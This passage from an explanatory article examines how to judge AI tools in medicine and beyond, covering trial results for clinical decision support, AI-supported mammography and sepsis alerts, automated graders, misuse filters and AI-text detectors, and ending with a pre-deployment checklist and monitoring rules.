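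Under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, a study would need nearly 130,000 patients to detect a drop of that size reliably. The errors that the tool prevents could be more dangerous than average, in which case a smaller trial would be enough. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such outcomes, and many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway.

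The 14-day limit is a weaker explanation for the lack of measured benefit. Two weeks is long enough to see whether most infections clear up, but better treatment of high blood pressure or diabetes might prevent a stroke years later. To get that benefit, officers with the tool would have to find or treat more of these patients now, and the trial found no sign that they did. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% without the tool, and started treatment for 17% of those patients, compared with 24%. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from what a long-term benefit would require.

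Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because the model cost only about four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each one prevented costs about $8, excluding software and staff. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient, although the team looked for this saving only after the trial.

The panel considered about 92% of the advice with red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of that. Newer models may give better advice than the 2025 version of GPT-4o, but Penda may gain more by finding out why clinicians don't follow good advice than by replacing the model.

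### More cancers found with half the reading

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden had a more favourable result. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and the trial tested using software to select which ones need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the cancers found.

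Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the Transpara program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

The radiologists first read each image without the marks, which should give some protection against automation bias. But they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers hoped that a high score would make radiologists look harder for cancer and that a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm.

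Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group:

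| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **False alarms (recalled, no cancer)** | 772 | 765 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and it narrowly passed. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the evidence.

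The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so more than two-thirds of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

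Two large, randomly assigned groups should start with about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger. Others may never have harmed the women who had them, in which case treatment was unnecessary.

The types of cancer found give some reason for optimism. AI-supported screening found 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less than screening without AI, and 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind, compared with six. It didn't find more of the lowest-grade cancers that are still confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening rounds should help to show whether the extra detections benefit patients, because earlier detection ought to leave fewer advanced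 cancers to find. The trial has not shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

The saving in radiologists' time doesn't depend on any of this. Sweden has too few breast radiologists, and the new procedure needed 48,444 fewer readings. False alarms barely changed, partly because the radiologists often overruled the program. Their instructions were to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls.

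The result comes from this whole procedure, carried out with one program, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists in southwest Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes smaller gains from other arrangements. In one study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancers being found, and in another, giving AI to radiologists who read alone led to 14% more. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

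### Sepsis alerts that doctors confirmed quickly

Without random assignment, it is much harder to tell whether a tool helped. Researchers studied a sepsis alert called TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Getting staff to notice the alerts was not the main difficulty.

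The best-known result comes from Adams and colleagues. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, they found that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed. The review treats this as evidence that an alert can improve patients' outcomes.

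But the alert had gone off for both groups, so the comparison is between quick and slow responses to an alert, and not between having TREWS and not having it. The patients may also have differed in ways that affected both the response and their chance of survival. Suppose 600 patients have obvious signs of sepsis and 10% of them die, while 400 have vague signs and 20% of them die. Suppose too that a quick response to the alert makes no difference to anyone. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones:

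| | Obvious signs | Vague signs | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed quickly** | 480 | 160 | 48 + 32 = 80 | 12.5% |
| **Not confirmed quickly** | 120 | 240 | 12 + 48 = 60 | 16.7% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower after quick confirmation even though the alert saved nobody. Researchers can remove such a difference by comparing patients with similar signs, but only if the records contain whatever made each case obvious or vague. A quiet ward might also respond faster to alerts and give better care overall. If doctors instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison will make a useful alert look worse than it is.

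The TREWS result is therefore a good reason to run a trial, and it fits the view that quick treatment saves lives. But a hospital can't use it to estimate how many deaths the system would prevent. To find that out, researchers would need to assign the alert at random to some wards or hospitals and compare deaths among all patients with sepsis, including those the model misses.

Trials of this kind are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, and only three looked at what happened when hospitals used the alerts. In one, a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Random assignment makes it likely that the alert caused this difference. Faster antibiotics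 are only a step towards better survival, but the trial is still better evidence of an alert's effect than the larger TREWS comparison.

### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

A hospital that can't run a trial may decide to keep checking the model's accuracy instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong, because a prediction can change treatment, which can change the outcome that researchers then use to score the prediction.

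Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare patients the side effects when they have little to gain, so it builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those predicted to survive. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to live that long. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

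Here is the example with numbers added. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing ones:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow-growing tumours (100)** | 60 | 60, still treated |
| **Fast-growing tumours (100)** | 40 | 20, no longer treated |
| **Model's AUROC** | 0.60 | 0.71 |

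The new policy causes 20 extra deaths within six months, and the AUROC goes up. The model has not changed, but the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so it ranks more pairs of patients correctly. Anyone who looked only at the AUROC would think the model was working better.

Conversely, a helpful model's AUROC can fall once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 1,000 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 have a 5% risk. Doctors use a model to find the first group and give them a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks in that group fall from 200 to 100, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 10% and 5%. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw this one.

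Calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change helped or harmed patients. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. The heart model predicted a 20% risk of heart attack, but only 10% of patients had one. Both models predicted twice the observed rate, so the hospital has to check whether patients did better or worse than before.

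Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks are perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not improved anyone's treatment in a way that affects the predicted outcome. Either doctors treat each kind of patient as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to that outcome.

Their mathematics covers a simple case, with two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a rising AUROC alone doesn't show that a model is causing harm. But in their simulations, harm didn't require unusually large treatment effects. It is most plausible where doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. For example, one purpose of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is to avoid overtreating patients with a poor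 prognosis. A referral to hospice can also mean giving up treatment that might have worked.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model can reveal some of this harm, but other changes at the hospital may also affect those outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for the other caregivers' patients. Agweyu and colleagues did this in Kenya.

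## Automated graders, filters and detectors outside medicine

The 99.2% agreement rate in the Doctronic study depended on a language model, GPT-4, which decided whether two treatment plans matched. Developers now use language models to grade many kinds of work, from legal answers to computer code. AI companies also use filters to find misuse in conversations, and universities use detectors to find AI-written essays. Agreement rates and accuracy figures can mislead for these tools in much the same ways as in medicine.

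### How developers validate a grader

An automated grader takes a question, an answer and usually a marking guide or a correct answer, and returns a mark. It can mark thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. To check it, developers have people mark a sample of the answers and calculate how often the grader's marks agree with the human marks.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, helped establish this practice. They showed pairs of chatbot answers to GPT-4 and to 58 people, mostly graduate students, and asked which answer was better. GPT-4 agreed with the people in 85% of comparisons, while the people agreed with one another in 81%. They concluded that strong models agree with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with one another.

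The 85% leaves out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66%, compared with 33% for random marking. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer checking whether a new version is slightly better than the last one should therefore expect agreement near 70%. On the difficult pairs of answers in *JudgeBench* (2024), a grader built on GPT-4o did little better than guessing (57% against 50%).

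Those models are old, and newer graders can do well when the marking criteria are concrete. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked AI-written software specifications against 852 criteria and agreed with each other on 89.6% of them. A single automated grader agreed with a person on 89.9%.

### Where graders fall short

Matters of taste are harder, and the usual comparison makes the grader look better than it is. Researchers often compare the grader with a panel's pooled label but compare the people only with one another. Suppose every person, and the grader, gives the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people will agree 68% of the time, but the grader will match the majority of five people 77% of the time. The grader will therefore appear nine points better than a person, even though they are equally accurate.

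He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, removed this advantage by comparing each person with the pooled label of the rest of the panel. On three sets of ratings, for code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code, the best automated graders from earlier studies then scored below the people overall. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage over people in judging the content of disputed code summaries also appeared when a person took the grader's place. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

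Agreement also depends on which people the developers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one grader score 1,600 news summaries that two panels had already rated. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed well with one another, so they weren't random, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the grader's scores did. The two panels had followed different procedures, so the study can't show why their ratings differed.

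A high agreement rate can also hide errors that mostly go one way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. Another 10.8% were answers that people accepted and the grader rejected, and only 0.9% were the reverse. As a result, the tested model's accuracy was 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to people. Other graders err in the opposite direction. On 50 medical items in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

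A grader may also mark answers from one source better than answers from another. *BenGER* (2026) used a statistical test to check whether a grader could replace a human marker in German law. Compared with one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by AI models. A grader's results on students' work are therefore a poor guide to how well it will mark a chatbot's.

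Using several automated graders doesn't necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated graders agreed with one another about human-rights cases far more than three people did, but each one's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average. However, the people agreed so little on some criteria that even a good grader might have matched their scores poorly.

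### A grader with 97.9% agreement

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) examines when a hospital could accept a model's answers about medical images without review. All its results depend on GPT-5-mini, which compared each answer with the official one and marked it right or wrong. GPT-5-mini's marks agreed with those of a string matcher, a program that checks whether two answers have the same text, on 97.9% of 128,613 answers to closed questions, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones.

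Of those answers, 84% were to multiple-choice questions from one collection, where agreement was 98.8%. Agreement on the other two collections was 93.8% and 90.8%. Many of the disagreements arose because the matcher can't recognise synonyms. One of the researchers checked 150 disagreements and found the grader right in 91.3%. The team estimates from this that the grader was wrong on 0.18% of closed items, assuming it was right whenever it agreed with the matcher. That assumption is plausible for multiple-choice questions, provided the official answers are correct.

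Free-form answers take more judgement to mark. The same researcher, who is not a medical expert, marked 200 of them without seeing the grader's marks, and the two sets of marks matched on 96.5%. All seven disagreements were among 45 answers to four types of question, where agreement was only 84%. No clinician took part, so we can't tell whether a doctor would have accepted the same answers. A layperson can see that "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" refers to the heart, but may not know whether two descriptions of diseased tissue mean the same thing. Because only one person marked the answers, there is also no rate of agreement between people to compare with the 96.5%.

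Even if the researcher was right every time, the grader's remaining errors affect the results. For pathology images, the researcher overturned one of 50 acceptances and three of 50 rejections. Because the grader had rejected 82% of all free-form pathology answers, overturning 6% of those rejections adds about five points to the models' accuracy. The team estimates that a person would have put accuracy at 22.5%, compared with the grader's 18.0%. Because the samples are small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 31%. The team reports the bias, and counting some good answers as errors makes its safety guarantees more cautious.

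### What grader errors do to a measured rate

False alarms distort a measured rate most when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and uses a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. For 10,000 answers:

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Safe answers flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 11.6% |
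| 1% | 90 | 990 | 10.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

If a new version halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only 7%. To detect that change reliably, the developer would need about 24,000 marked answers from each version, compared with about 2,300 if the marks were perfect.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The measured rate is the sum of the true and false flags:

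measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a measured rate of 11.6%, this is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8, or 2%.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator is the Youden index, which is zero for a grader that guesses, so the formula is undefined. For a grader only slightly better than guessing, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

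The formula can also give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made a similar point. The model's specificity was 96.8% on a test sample, so the formula gives a negative rate whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. The researchers replaced these negative rates with zero.

A developer has to estimate a grader's specificity from a limited number of human marks, which is the main difficulty when failures are rare. If a grader passes 180 of 200 answers that people consider safe, its specificity could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. If it flags 11.6% of answers as failures, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 7%. To estimate a true rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the developer would need more than 5,000 safe answers marked by people. People could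 get about the same precision without the grader by marking 750 answers chosen at random.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for the answers people checked and the answers being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the new answers are better or worse on average, as long as those error rates hold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case where the error rates differed between two models answering a set of biology questions. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers, but considerably better on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

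Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from people's marks on a sample of each model's answers and uses the grader only to refine the result. It correctly put Gemma ahead, by an estimated 15 points, but its interval did not include the true difference. Fiedler recommends checking the grader's error rates on each model before comparing them, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

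### Filters for rare misuse

Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations with a chatbot are harmful, and that a filter has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags 99 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.999%. Using the share of flagged conversations to estimate the rate of misuse would also give a figure about 100 times too high.

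Whether this filter is useful depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. Suspending the user automatically would punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. But if a flag only sends the conversation to a second check, the filter has reduced the work from 10 million conversations to about 10,000 and lost only one harmful one. The second check can then be slower and more expensive. Suppose it has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the conversations it receives:

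| Stage | Conversations left | Harmful ones among them | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before filtering** | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
| **After the first filter** | 10,099 | 99 | 1% |
| **After the second check** | 194 | 94 | 48% |

At two minutes per conversation, a person could read the last 194 in a working day but would need more than eight weeks of full-time work to read the 10,099. The second check may do worse in practice, because the harmless conversations that reach it, such as a crime writer's questions about poison, are the ones that most resemble harmful ones. If it flagged 20% of those instead of 1%, about 2,100 conversations would remain, and fewer than one in 20 would be harmful. A developer should therefore measure the second check's specificity on conversations the first filter has flagged.

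Both of the first filter's error rates are difficult to measure. A filter that raises no false alarms in a test on 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.37%, or 37,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate if people review only flagged conversations, because they never count the harmful ones the filter missed, just as a hospital that biopsies only flagged patients never counts missed cancers. In this example, only one of the nearly 10 million unflagged conversations is harmful, and a random sample would almost certainly not include it. The developer therefore has to test the filter on known harmful conversations, which may be easier to recognise than those in ordinary use.

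### Detectors of AI-written text

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, described in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). They ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still cites the result as evidence that detectors fail, but the result may not apply to current detectors.

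*Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several AI-text detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common, and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they also have a "mixed" label. Counting "mixed" as AI use made Pangram's false-positive rate much higher and GPTZero's only slightly higher. GPTZero's rate became about ten times as high when the researchers also accepted less confident results. A university therefore needs to know which label and confidence level produced the low error rate it has read about.

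Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a degree. A student who honestly writes 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 1%, and a 4% chance if it is 0.1%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If a detector instead reacts to a person's writing style, most students will never get a false flag and a few will get them repeatedly. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake some autistic people's writing for AI.

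The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many students use AI. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of the others, 91% of its flags are correct when 10% of essays are AI-written, but only 48% are correct when 1% of essays are. A university doesn't know which rate is closer to its own.

A false accusation can leave a student with a misconduct finding and a long effort to overturn it. DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a brief that the Chinese news site generated with AI, reports that an Adelphi University student won a court case in New York in January 2026 over an essay the university had called 100% AI-generated. The court reportedly criticised the university for denying the student a proper appeal and relying too heavily on Turnitin's detector. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that some writers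 fear that editors' use of detectors will lose them work or damage their reputation before they can defend themselves.

In response to the 2023 findings, Turnitin said its own detector had significantly more false positives for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Most other makers also recommend a minimum length. This is a reasonable limit, but it doesn't help a student whose university ignores it. It also doesn't answer Goldbach's main objection, which is that nobody can verify the number a detector gives, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source for a hearing panel to examine. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism checkers, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work.

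### Which clinical habits carry over

Testing a tool where people will use it matters as much here as in a hospital. This means testing a grader on answers from the models it will mark, and a detector on essays by the university's own students, including those writing in a second language. Developers can also publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives instead of an agreement rate, and choose a cut-off based on how much harm each type of error does.

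Repeating a validation is much easier for automated graders than for medical models. A hospital may need months to collect new cases, but a developer can store a set of human-marked answers and test every new version of a grader on it in an hour. Developers also need to repeat the test on the same version, because language models can give different marks to the same answer. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini again with the same instructions, 5.5% of its marks changed.

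Some graded tasks have a better reference standard than most of medicine does. A computer can check a proof or run a program against tests without an expert's opinion. But no later event will show whether a summary was well written, so follow-up can't replace an expert panel. Essays written before ChatGPT are good evidence of a detector's false-positive rate on older writing, but often only the student knows who wrote a new essay.

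Doctors also rarely act on a screening result alone. They confirm a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, and a reviewer can similarly check a flagged conversation by reading it, but there is no equivalent test for an essay flagged for cheating. Drafts or a conversation with the student can help, though neither is conclusive. The correction for grader errors can't show whether one student cheated, because it applies to a rate across many essays.

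Randomised trials are hardest to apply to misuse filters. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare rates of interval cancer, which affected nearly two in every 1,000. Serious harm from a chatbot conversation is presumably far rarer, and a company may never learn of it.

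## Checking a claim before deployment

Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head, and advertises "95% agreement with specialists". The hospital wants to move flagged scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. Before buying, it can ask eight questions in this order:

| Question | What would answer it | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Which decision will it change?** | The maker's statement of intended use and the hospital's own written plan | Nobody can name the action that follows a flag, or the maker tested the program for a different use |
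| **Which labels?** | The study protocol | The specialists saw the program's output before labelling, or nobody can say how they labelled |
| **Which patients?** | A list of test sites and of excluded cases | The test left out a group that the hospital often treats |
| **How many rare cases?** | The number of positive cases, with a 95% interval for sensitivity | The interval's lower end is below the sensitivity the hospital needs |
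| **Which errors?** | Counts of true and false positives and negatives at the cut-off the hospital will use | The maker won't supply the counts |
| **Compared with what?** | The same counts for current practice, and net benefit | Current practice does as well |
| **Tested where?** | An external validation of the version on sale | There is none, and the maker won't let the hospital run one |
| **With what effect?** | A trial, or a careful comparison of patients' outcomes | There are signs of harm, or there is no trial and the program will act without a doctor's check |

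### Questioning the 95%

The company tested its program as an aid to radiologists who still read every scan, and the hospital plans to use it the same way. If the hospital had planned to send patients home whenever the program found nothing, it should have stopped at the first question.

Two radiologists labelled 2,150 scans without seeing the program's output, and the company dropped the 150 on which the radiologists disagreed. The program matched the label on 1,900 of the remaining 2,000, or 95%. If all the dropped scans were counted as errors, its agreement rate would fall to 88%. The hospital should also ask whether later scans or surgery confirmed any of the labels. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers 36 eye-imaging products, found that 22% of the studies used human performance as the only reference standard.

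All the scans came from one trauma centre, where many patients had been in car crashes, whereas the hospital mostly scans older people who have fallen at home. The FDA suggests testing at three or more US sites in different regions in its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It also wants separate results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, site and make of equipment.

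Of the 2,000 scans, 100 showed bleeding. The program found 60 of these, so its sensitivity is 60%, with a confidence interval from 50% to 70%. It found only three of the 12 small bleeds typical of older people's falls, a sensitivity of 25%, with an interval from 5% to 57%. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) complains that researchers often report such figures to two or three decimal places with no interval.

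The program also raised 60 false alarms. Together with the 40 misses, that makes 100 errors in 2,000 scans, which gives the company's figure of 95% accuracy. A program that never flagged a scan would also have been 95% accurate.

Comparing the program with what the hospital does now is more useful. Suppose staff already mark 70 of every 100 bleeds as urgent based on symptoms, and those 70 include 48 of the 60 bleeds the program flags. The program would then bring forward 12 more bleeds and add up to 60 false alarms. That is acceptable if a false alarm only moves a scan up the queue, although patients with the 18 bleeds that neither the staff nor the program flagged would wait slightly longer.

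Nobody outside the company has tested the program. Cabitza and colleagues advise treating results from held-out patients in the training population as an upper bound on performance elsewhere. That is a sensible default, though a model can score higher at a new hospital if the cases there are easier. The hospital should also check the version number, because a validation of last year's software may not apply to this year's. Only 27% of the eye-imaging studies reported which version they had tested.

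There is no evidence yet on patients' outcomes, but this doesn't necessarily rule out a tool that only reorders a queue. The answers so far justify testing the program on the hospital's own scans, particularly those of older people, but are not enough to justify buying it.

### From stored scans to live use

The company's study was a retrospective test, which uses stored cases. Such tests are inexpensive and can rule out a poor model in days. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 56 studies and official documents, describes them as a possible feasibility stage before clinical testing. Retrospective tests can't show how the program performs on a live feed, because someone has usually removed the failed scans and filled gaps in the records.

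The hospital's next step is an external test on its own past scans. Using 2,000 consecutive scans would show the program's local sensitivity, its positive predictive value and where it performs poorly, but not whether its flags would have arrived in time.

During a silent run, the program processes each new scan as it arrives but shows its results only to the evaluators. The Boston study ran Epic's sepsis model this way. A silent run can reveal that scans from one machine never reach the program, or that flags arrive too late because they take 12 minutes and radiologists open urgent scans within 10. It also gives a realistic alert count. At 50 scans a day, the hospital should expect about three flags a day and will need about 40 days to collect 100 bleeds. Before starting, the evaluators have to decide what to do if the program finds a bleed that the radiologist missed. A silent run can't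 show how staff will respond to flags, since they don't see any.

In a supervised pilot, a few radiologists see the program's flags but still read every scan, and they record when and why they overrule it. A pilot can reveal confusing displays, ignored alerts and excessive trust. But it involves few patients, and the staff are often volunteers who know someone is watching, so good results may not last. It also can't measure the effect on outcomes without a comparison group.

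The hospital needs a randomised trial or a stepped rollout to measure the program's effect on patients. Suppose the hospital belongs to a group with six emergency departments. In a stepped rollout, one department starts using the program each month, in random order, until all six have it. In any month before the last, researchers can compare departments that have the program with those that don't, so they can separate its effect from the effects of a busy winter or a new treatment. Comparing six departments could show whether patients with bleeding get treatment sooner, but six would probably be too few to detect a small change in deaths. No trial can show that a benefit will last after the trial ends.

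### Monitoring, and when to switch the program off

A model that succeeds in a trial can later perform worse because conditions change, a problem called drift. The FDA's draft lists changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and user behaviour. Duplicate records or missing values can also cause drift. The FDA warns that staff may not notice it when a process is highly automated, or when the people who see a prediction aren't the ones who learn the patient's outcome.

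The simplest checks don't need labels. If the number of flags rises from three a day to six, staff will notice within a week. They will know something has changed, but they have to compare flags with diagnoses to learn whether the program has become worse.

The comparison is easy here because radiologists read every scan and so also count the bleeds the program misses. In a month with 1,500 scans and 75 bleeds, a program with 60% sensitivity should find about 45. The hospital could decide in advance to suspend the program, pending a review, in any month when it finds fewer than 37. If sensitivity stayed at 60%, this would happen by chance about once every three or four years. If sensitivity fell to 45%, the count would be below 37 in about three months out of four. If it fell only to 55%, that would happen in about one month in seven, so the hospital should also look at totals over a longer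 period.

The rule should name the person who can switch the program off and describe how staff will work without it. It should also suit the tool. Flagging a scan doesn't change whether it shows bleeding, so a fall in sensitivity means the tool is performing worse. For a tool that helps prevent the event it predicts, accuracy can fall because the tool is working, so the rule should depend on patients' outcomes instead.

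### Reporting standards and a tool for judging bias

Readers can answer many of the eight questions from published studies if researchers report those studies fully. Four guidelines, each for a different kind of study, list what to report. A fifth document, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge how far to trust the results.

| Standard | Kind of study | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **TRIPOD+AI (2024)** | Building or testing a prediction model | Source of the data, missing data, sample size, performance in different groups |
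| **STARD-AI (2025)** | Comparing an AI test with a reference standard | How researchers chose patients, labels and cut-offs |
| **DECIDE-AI (2022)** | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How users interacted with the tool, errors, safety problems |
| **CONSORT-AI (2020)** | Randomised trials | Version of the software, how staff supplied inputs and used outputs, analysis of errors |
| **PROBAST+AI (2025)** | Judging a prediction study, usually after publication | Whether the methods could have distorted the result, and whether the study fits the reader's purpose |

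Researchers can follow the four reporting guidelines and still do poor work, because the guidelines cover how openly they describe what they did. For example, a team could follow TRIPOD+AI faithfully while reporting a model that relied on one doctor's labels and was tested on 12 positive cases.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) would expose that study's weaknesses. It has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how it tested one. The two sets are separate because how well a model was built doesn't determine whether it was tested fairly. Several questions concern problems that have distorted results for real systems. One is whether the model's inputs would be available when someone needs the prediction. Another is whether a team that corrected for rare cases tested the model on uncorrected data. A third is whether the team assessed performance properly, for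 example by reporting calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

Readers also rate applicability, meaning how well the patients, inputs and outcome match their own intended use. The trauma-centre study could have a low risk of bias and still get a poor applicability rating from a hospital that treats older people. PROBAST+AI doesn't assess whether using a model helps patients, so readers can use a good rating to answer at most the first seven questions.

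Researchers have often fallen short of these standards. Moons and colleagues report that reviews consistently found most studies of AI prediction models to be poorly conducted and reported, with a high risk of bias. Common faults were small samples, poor handling of missing data and failure to deal with overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data. The reviews that informed PROBAST+AI came before TRIPOD+AI, so they show why the newer standards were needed but not whether researchers now follow them.

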